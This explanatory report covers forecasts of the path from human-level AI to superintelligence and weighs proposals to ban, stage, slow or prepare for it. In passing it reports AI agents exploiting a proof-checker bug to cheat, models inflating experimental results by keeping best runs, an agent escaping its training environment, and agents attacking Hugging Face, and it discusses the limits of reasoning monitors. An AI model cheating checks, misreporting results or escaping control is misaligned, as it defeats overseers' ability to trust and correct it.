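| Scaling | Developers train larger models on more data with more computing power | Shortages of money, energy, chips or good data; a ceiling on present methods; no good test of general ability beyond the human level |
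| New methods | Researchers replace or greatly change today's way of building AI | New ideas get harder to find, and may prove their worth only in costly large-scale trials |
| Groups of agents | Many human-level systems work as one organisation | Every extra agent needs computing power and energy, and larger groups need more coordination |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI does the research that produces better AI | Experiments and chip-making take time; models can get worse when they learn from their own output; developers lack reliable tests |

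Laws or agreements could slow all four, although competition between companies and countries works against restraint.

Scaling is the only route with a long enough record to extrapolate. Its most immediate problem is that developers may run out of good new text later this decade. AI can generate more, but models trained repeatedly on their own raw output tend to get worse. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, avoided this by searching ahead for strong moves and then training its network to choose those moves directly. The rules of the game determined who had won, so the new data were reliable. There is no such check on the text a model generates to train itself to negotiate a treaty.

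New methods are the hardest route to forecast. Today's models mostly stop learning when their training ends, and many researchers think AI will need to overcome such limits just to reach human level. AI may also face what Genewein and colleagues call an abstraction barrier, meaning that it can only recombine concepts people have already formed. If so, individual systems might stay near human level for a long time. The group imagines a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. The barrier is the strongest reason they give to expect a lasting human-level stage, but it is only a hypothesis, and far too little text survives from before Newton to run the experiment.

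Even if the barrier is real, enough copies of a human-level system might together outperform large groups of experts. An organisation of AI workers might also need fewer layers of management than a human one, because its chief executive could talk to every employee.

Recursive self-improvement can take several forms, which Genewein and colleagues compare with the ways humans became more capable. AI can improve its own code and chips, much as evolution changed human genes. It can produce proofs, programs and other material for later models to learn from, as people pass on knowledge in books. Groups of agents can also specialise, just as Einstein could work on general relativity because other people grew his food. Specialisation frees resources for more agents, which can then specialise further.

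Each form requires a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. In a 2026 experiment, agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A developer who trained the next model on every proof the checker accepted would have taught it to cheat.

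### The growth of effective compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year because of better hardware (1.5 times), more investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). At that rate, it doubles about every three and a half months and grows a thousandfold in three years. The estimate is very uncertain. Some recent estimates of the gain from algorithms are about 6 times a year, which would raise the total to 22.5 times.

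If one knew how much more effective compute a superintelligence needs than a human-level system, one could calculate how long the human-level stage would last:

years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth)

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap of 100 times | Gap of 1,000 times | Gap of 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (all three trends continue) | 2 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| 4.5 times (investment stops growing) | 3 years | 4.6 years | 9 years |
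| 1.5 times (only hardware improves) | 11 years | 17 years | 34 years |

Nobody knows how large the gap is between human-level AI and superintelligence. A new method could shrink it suddenly, but if present methods have a limit below superintelligence, no amount of computing power alone would close it.

Growth in effective compute is also different from growth in ability. The figure for algorithms measures how much less computing developers need to match performance that AI has already reached, so it doesn't show how hard the next level will be. Ability rises by equal steps each year if every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount, but it grows tenfold a year if it rises in proportion to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, as is anything in between. Developers can also use the extra computing to serve more customers or run more copies,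 neither of which makes the best model more capable.

### When AI research would speed itself up

AI that does AI research could raise these growth rates, but only under a certain condition. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let r be the number of times AI's efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. More efficient AI gets through more research each day, so each doubling of efficiency takes

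2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster. If r is below 1, they come more and more slowly, even though the AI researchers keep improving. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
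| 1.2 | 11 months | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of the research group Forethought call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, because it could happen without new chips.

A shortage of chips could still prevent this acceleration, because AI research needs experiments and experiments use chips. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI researchers makes research only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because they have no more chips for experiments than before. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 1/0.6, or about 1.7, so an r of 1.2 would no longer be enough. But better algorithms can reduce the number of chips each experiment uses, which would lower the threshold for r again.

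The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on implausible assumptions about growth. He points out that good ideas become harder to find and that a single slow input can hold up everything else. Computer chips are the standard example of the first problem, since keeping up their historical rate of improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

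Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. That is a good answer for the thinking part of research, but the extra researchers would still compete for the same chips to run their experiments.

Even if Thorstad is right that acceleration cannot last, the human-level stage could still be short. Growth that looks explosive at first usually levels off in an S-shaped curve, and superintelligence might lie on the steep part. With r at 0.7, the first three doublings in the table would still take only a little over four years and make AI eight times as efficient. How much that matters depends on the size of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, which is unknown.

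Nobody has a reliable value of r for AI research as a whole. In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimate a related quantity, which is how much effective research effort rises for each point AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI ability. Jaffe and Sherburn explain in *TasteVal* (2026) that self-improvement sustains itself in this model only if effort rises by more than about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues put the figure at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI speeds up research. By that estimate, AI cannot yet keep its own progress accelerating. But the estimate leaves out research taste, the skill of choosing good problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

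### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn built a test of the experimental part of research taste. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed second AI system writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

They also recruited 24 human experts, gave each task to at least two of them under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt for comparison. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model used experimental compute twice as efficiently.

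Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, while the experts' cost $9,123. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. If both trends continued for a year, models would reach a given score with a sixteenth of the computing, but their final scores would not quite double. Most of the recent progress has therefore come from reaching good results sooner rather than reaching better ones.

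Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality and found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. None of the human submissions had one either, so the finding is weak evidence of a limit on AI. The tasks may be too short for real invention, or may not need it.

The tasks also come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or more, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

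If the recent trend carried over to leading laboratories, better taste would increase what each unit of experimental compute achieves by about 15% for every point on the capabilities index. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, adding this effect would make self-improvement sustain itself under most of their assumptions, provided AI ran the entire laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, self-improvement would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

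Jaffe and Sherburn also put the same trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, using settings chosen by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe both results as naive extrapolations. Still, the size of the change shows how much forecasts depend on a skill that nobody had measured this way before.

### Epoch's test of a complete discovery

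Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery from beginning to end (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with a method people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method.

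GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% under a more generous assessment that ignores how much Sol's method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. The best of ten identical runs scores, on average, about one and a half standard deviations above a typical run, even if the method has no effect. People would have to check all such reports, and if AI produced thousands of them, the checking could become the bottleneck.

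The human paper was probably in the newer models' training data, yet they still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

But the comparison is harsh, because the human method was a published success, and many teams of researchers with the same computing budget would have found nothing as good. A fairer test would also give the task to several human teams, as Jaffe and Sherburn did with their task. Epoch's early results also cover only one invention, and the models might have done better or worse on another.

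Other evidence suggests that AI does best when it has a clear target. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses two earlier case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) distinguishes shallow from deep improvements to AI. An AI system made a piece of software used in AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task said the system's strategy was like that of the best humans, but better executed. Muon, a training method from original human research, was a deeper improvement. It cut the training time of a small language model by 21%.

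Shallow improvements can still add up, since ten gains of 7% nearly double efficiency. But if AI can make only shallow improvements, progress could speed up for a while and then slow once it has found most of them.

AI companies already use AI for much of this work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Anthropic also said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, OpenAI said the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but acknowledged that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

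### Uneven abilities and repeated change

AI is as uneven at research as it is at other work. The best models choose experiments more efficiently than experts, but in the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, they were worse at judging whether a small improvement was real or due to chance. The strongest human researchers measured the random variation first and ignored any smaller gain, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

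By the time AI's weakest skills reach the level of a typical person, its strongest will probably be far beyond anyone's. AI may therefore never go through a period of being about as good as a person at everything. It would pass human level in mathematics one year, in choosing experiments another, and perhaps in counting coffee mugs later.

A few persistent weaknesses could still delay superintelligence for years, because the strict definition requires AI to outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. In the meantime, people would live with systems that were superhuman at some kinds of work and unreliable at others. A planner who waited for a clear announcement of human-level AI might miss the most important changes.

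Genewein and colleagues conclude that society may face a series of transformations, as AI leads to breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another. Many people instead expect one great change when human-level AI arrives. The time between transformations depends on the same bottlenecks that limit the benefits of superintelligence. If experiments, construction and permits take long enough, decades might pass between one transformation and the next.

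If such changes come every few years, measures designed for a single change could fail. For example, a government might respond to human-level AI by paying each displaced worker to retrain once. By the end of a three-year course, effective compute could have grown a thousandfold, and AI might already be able to do the worker's new job too.

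## Plans to limit, stage, prohibit or prepare for superintelligence

If AI passes human level unevenly and perhaps quickly, governments and companies will have little time to decide how to respond. Some people want to prohibit superintelligence, while others would allow it in stages, slow it down or prepare for its effects. Most of these plans depend on knowing how close AI is to becoming superhuman. No test measures this directly, so planners use simpler measures, such as the computing power that goes into a model or how well it predicts text.

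### Proposals for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until the public strongly supports doing so and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. The first signers included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the businessman Richard Branson and Prince Harry. Bengio said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that scientists must first work out how to design AI that is fundamentally incapable of harming people.

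The Statement would allow human-level AI and specialised systems. It leaves open who would decide whether a particular system had gone too far.

A bill in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The ban's scope would depend heavily on what "surpasses" means. It would cover a chess program if beating people at one intellectual skill were enough. If AI had to beat people at every skill, a system that could break into any computer in the world would remain legal as long as it was worse than people at some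 minor task, such as counting objects.

MIRI's proposed treaty avoids this difficulty by limiting computing power instead of intelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of calculations developers could use to train a model, track AI chips and check how their owners used them. People could keep using today's AI where it was safe.

A cap on computing would not be enough, because algorithms improve. If researchers kept cutting the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, then after five years a training run at the cap would achieve what had once taken 243 times as much computation. MIRI therefore also wants to outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to enforce. Such research would be much harder to police than chips, because a new algorithm may fit on a few pages, while a large data centre uses as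 much electricity as a city.

Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence needs, so a cautious cap on computing has to be well below the likely amount. Such a cap would probably forbid some AI that was both safe and useful.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, does not want to lose its benefits, and believes that developers can make it safe. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the first objection applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everybody. The question is reasonable because MIRI's plan depends on China taking part. So far, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller commitment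 than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

### Conditions for lifting a ban

DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* (2026), a guide for student debaters, argues that the Statement amounts to a permanent ban. Scientists could not agree that superintelligence was safe without studying a real system, and the ban would stop anyone from building one. The public might also oppose superintelligence whatever the evidence, as many people still oppose nuclear power and genetically modified crops decades after scientists judged them safe.

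The argument about scientists is too strong. Engineers can approve a new type of nuclear reactor before anyone has run one, because they have tested the fuel, pumps and steel separately and have a theory of how the parts behave together. To approve a superintelligence in the same way, they would need a theory of how an AI system's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable. Bengio's upper limit on the chance of training a dangerous predictor is an early attempt at such a theory, but nobody has measured the numbers that go into it. So the condition isn't circular, but it requires knowledge that may take decades to find or may not exist.

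It is also vague. Two scientists could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it was safe, because one would accept a 2% risk of catastrophe and the other only a one-in-a-million risk.

Public consent may be harder to get, because people often come to trust a technology by seeing it work. Many were uneasy about in vitro fertilisation before the first birth in 1978, and healthy children probably did more to reassure them than any argument. A ban on superintelligence would rule out such evidence, though years of well-behaved human-level AI might partly substitute for it.

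Polls suggest that Americans want caution. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which DebateUS cites, 64% of American adults thought that developers should either wait until superhuman AI was proven safe and controllable or never build it. The figure combines two answers, so it doesn't show how many people would accept superhuman AI if it were proven safe. Only 37% were concerned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, so at least 27% of adults wanted to wait or stop without sharing that concern. Some of them may have been among the 74% who worried about AI concentrating power in technology companies, and proof that superintelligence would obey its owners would hardly reassure those people.

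The institute that ran the survey also campaigns for the ban, and the options it offered made waiting attractive. Few people would say that developers should go ahead before they know a technology is safe. Someone told that waiting might delay a cure for dementia could well answer differently. The survey is better evidence of general unease than of support for a ban, and 73% of respondents also supported robust regulation of AI.

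### OpenAI's proposal for staged limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI should pass human level in stages. OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on limits to how smart AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

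Altman and Brockman want the same standards for every developer, so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones. They point out that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which hurt its competitive position. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the pause came after an agent escaped from its training environment.

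To set the thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. A language model gives a probability to every token, or fragment of text, that might come next. Its log-perplexity shows how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually followed:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first actual token, p₂ to the second, and so on for all N tokens in the test. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a 100% chance would score 0.

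OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure a week earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's scores as a first step, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities he linked to them. The middle column of the table converts each score into the geometric mean of the probabilities.

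| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

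A developer can calculate a model's perplexity before turning it into a product, and the score doesn't depend on how much of the research AI did. But no perplexity score corresponds to human-level intelligence, and OpenAI wants to limit AI relative to people. How well a person guesses the next fragment of a computer program would be a poor measure of their intelligence.

Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, as Yudkowsky pointed out and Pachocki accepts. A limit of 0.70 would therefore stop developers at an unfamiliar point. That is a sensible precaution, but nobody could say whether that point was dangerous.

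### Why perplexity is hard to compare across companies

Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, and this alone can change the score. Suppose two models each assign a 1,000-byte passage log probabilities that add up to −200. If one company's method divides the passage into 250 tokens, its model scores 0.80. If the other's divides it into 200, its model scores 1.00. The models predict the passage equally well, but a limit of 0.90 would stop only one of them.

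Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests measuring bits per byte, which fixes this particular problem by spreading the total over the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Both models in the example would then score about 0.29. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes Suleyman's announcement that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft divides text as OpenAI does and had permission to use OpenAI's test data.

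Choosing the test data is harder. OpenAI measures its models on a snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A company that trains its models on other programming languages, or mainly on scientific papers, would get a worse score on that code even if its models were just as capable. A shared test would also have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would predict it too well. Some trusted body would have to keep the test and run it on every company's models.

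The most serious weakness is that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists shortcomings Pachocki himself identified, including that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI built until late 2025, including its first reasoning models. Companies that agreed on such a limit now would have a strong incentive to improve their models in ways it did not measure.

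Pachocki also lists the difficulty that text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but only a fifth if it is 0.30. Equal steps on the scale may therefore represent very different gains in ability, and the steps should matter more as models approach the minimum.

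The scores may be misleading even within one company. GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4, and thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's published graph may not correct for this. Most other companies have no published scores to compare.

Researchers who want to slow AI down mostly welcomed the disclosure, despite these problems. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to base limits on. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Anthropic prefers tests of particular abilities, but thezvi complains that it has not named one that could replace perplexity. He also thinks American securities law may keep Anthropic from publishing comparable figures until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

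### The first test of safeguards

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Its main method at present is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) have released data and code for measuring how well this method works. Their score, g-mean2, multiplies the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of innocent behaviour it does not flag.

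A monitor with a high score could still raise a great many false alarms for people to investigate. If it correctly classified 95% of misbehaving agents and 95% of well-behaved ones, it would score 0.90. Among a million agents, 100 of which misbehaved, it would catch 95 but also raise about 50,000 false alarms. A useful threshold would need to specify how rare false alarms should be and who had to investigate them.

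OpenAI has not published a pass mark. Pachocki gives a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning as an example of a suitable milestone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he does not define the milestone or explain who would verify it. Constantin adds that Altman and Brockman have not said where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

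These details determine whether the plan would restrain anyone. AISI has found that models are becoming harder to monitor, so a demanding test might stop the leading companies almost immediately. The same companies would presumably help write the test, and would have a strong incentive to choose one they could pass.

Monitoring also does not solve the problem of the child king who cannot judge his regent's advice. People could read every line of a superintelligence's reasoning and still be unable to tell whether its advice was good.

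### Slowing development

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included senior executives, and Willison counted 1,324 names by early August. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown.

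*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that the signers gave the automation of AI research as their reason. They also acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further and proposed a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he now thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet.

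His plan begins with independent evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI later did the same. thezvi writes that neither company has fully kept this promise, since both want to protect their trade secrets.

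In November Amodei added a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve future ones. Amodei suggests the law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

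A fixed wait has more effect as development gets faster. If a new generation of models takes three months, waiting another 14 days adds about 15%. If AI shortened the work to two weeks, the same wait would double the time. Even if the work took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait only four. But the rule would not limit how much better each generation could be, and companies could keep using their older models for research during the wait. The rule would slow progress toward superintelligence but would not prevent anyone from reaching it.

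Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waits are too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. The arithmetic supports him as long as training a new model takes months. Amodei also proposes that developers be required to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable, and that government be able to block unsafe models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody knows how to tell reliably what a model might do in future. They warn that approval could become a formality that lets dangerous work continue.

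Other critics question Anthropic's sincerity. Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes much of the plan but points out that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, which would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Anthropic also says in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A company can sincerely want a rule for everybody while refusing to follow it alone. If Congress considers a strong bill, Anthropic's support for it would be a better test of its intentions than an essay.

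### Human-level AI as a safety researcher

Extra time before superintelligence is useful only if people spend it making AI safer, and human-level AI could do much of that work. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability within four years, then run many copies of it to work out how to align superintelligence. The company promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders resigned, but the idea has survived in the industry.

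OpenAI's agents now do a large amount of research, though not only on safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's researchers get 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own. That figure measures effort, not results. According to Fortune (2026), people still had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Researchers handed over hardly any high-level planning.

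The same agents that speed up safety research also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. Suppose that at today's pace, people would need three years to solve a safety problem and four years to build the system that makes it urgent, leaving a year to spare. If AI makes safety research twice as fast and capability research three times as fast, the solution takes 18 months and the dangerous system takes 16, so the solution arrives two months too late.

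Pachocki thinks AI will help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the acceleration he considers possible in training. One likely reason is that there is a ready-made score for a training method but not for good alignment. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, AI lost at least half its efficiency when it could not see how its work would be marked.

People would also have to trust the AI doing the safety research, since an AI with bad goals could recommend methods that left those goals in place. This is an argument for using human-level systems, whose proposals people can still check if they make the effort.

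The plan therefore works best combined with a slowdown. In the example, a developer that stopped increasing capability at human level could assign all its AI researchers to the safety problem and solve it before anything more dangerous existed. If the developer only promised them a share of its computers, it would be relying on safety research to finish before more dangerous systems were built.

### The White House accord

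The US government's plan contains no limit on capability. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the executives came from AI developers: Elon Musk from xAI, Brockman from OpenAI, Zuckerberg from Meta, Amodei from Anthropic and Sundar Pichai from Google. The sixth was Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia.

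Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control.

1. Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too.
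4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the results and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to update their safety standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump wants AI companies to police themselves. The signers accept that turning the commitments into law over time may make sense.

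A company could build a superintelligence and still comply with the whole accord. Its auditors would check whether its controls were working as intended, but the accord sets no standard for what the controls must achieve. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or method of testing, so two companies could pass very different tests. Some important developers are also missing from the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

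The accord may still be useful to people who want stricter rules. Limits based on perplexity would need outside auditors, and companies would need somewhere to negotiate the limits. Pachocki has already suggested perplexity as a subject for the standards the companies promised to develop.

### Preparation and deterrence

Other planners assume that superintelligence may arrive whatever governments do to stop it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list problems that rapid progress could bring all at once. These include takeover by AI or by the people who control it, new weapons of mass destruction, the legal status of digital minds and claims to resources in space. Many of these could perhaps wait until a superintelligence can help with them, but some decisions would have to be made before then. For example, if a company's AI had already replaced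 a country's soldiers, there might be no one left to enforce a superintelligence's advice on how to divide power fairly.

This kind of preparation does not require a precise measure of intelligence. A law that forbids an army of machines to obey one person's unlawful orders is useful whether the machines are about as intelligent as human soldiers or far more so. The main difficulty is persuading a busy legislature to spend time on a problem that does not yet exist.

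*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence. A country that saw a rival nearing an overwhelming lead in AI would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing its data centres. Because every country would face the same threat, none would try to get far ahead. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Wang now runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, which would be an obvious target for such sabotage.

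Deterrence requires governments to know how close their rivals are to superintelligence, and to know it earlier than any other plan requires. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the algorithms inside it. Suppose one in 20 large projects is about to produce a superintelligence, and spies flag 90% of those but also 10% of the rest. About two-thirds of the flagged projects would be false alarms. Missile silos are much easier to recognise, and even with them, false alarms have come close to starting wars.

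### If superintelligence comes soon, late or never

People have to choose among these plans before they know when, or whether, superintelligence will arrive. The table compares how each plan would do if superintelligence were two years away, 20 years away or impossible.

| Plan | Two years away | Twenty years away | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or treaty | Probably too slow to take effect | Gives time for research, but gets harder to enforce | Costs the benefits of any AI above the cap |
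| Staged limits | Useful only if companies agree on the first limit within months | Leaves time to replace perplexity with better measures | Costs little beyond testing |
| Speed limits | Gain weeks or months when they matter most | Make little difference for many years | Slightly delay useful AI |
| Safety research by AI | May lose the race with capability research | Has time to produce and check results | Makes ordinary AI more reliable |
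| Preparation | Covers only the most urgent laws | Some plans go out of date | Still helps with human-level AI |
| Deterrence | Could provoke a war in a crisis | Needs decades of accurate spying | Risks war over something impossible |

An early arrival of superintelligence would be worst for plans that need a treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and had still not come into force 30 years later. Pachocki thinks AI could bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027. Agreements among a few companies, and rules that one government imposes on companies in its territory, are quicker to make than treaties. That favours starting with staged limits and waiting periods, even for people who think only a ban would be enough in the end.

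If superintelligence is far off, cheap computing becomes the main problem for plans to limit it. If hardware keeps improving at its present rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $300,000 in 20 years, even without better algorithms. An agreement among six American companies would then have little effect, because thousands of firms and universities could afford the work. A treaty that required every chip to be tracked might work for longer, but inspectors would have to check more places each year, perhaps including ordinary offices.

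If superintelligence proves impossible, a ban that applied only to superintelligence would do no harm. MIRI's cap on computing would do some, because it would also stop developers from building better AI below that level, including systems that might have found new medicines. Preparation would keep the most value. Millions of obedient human-level AIs could still help one person seize a country, so a law against using them that way would still be worth having.
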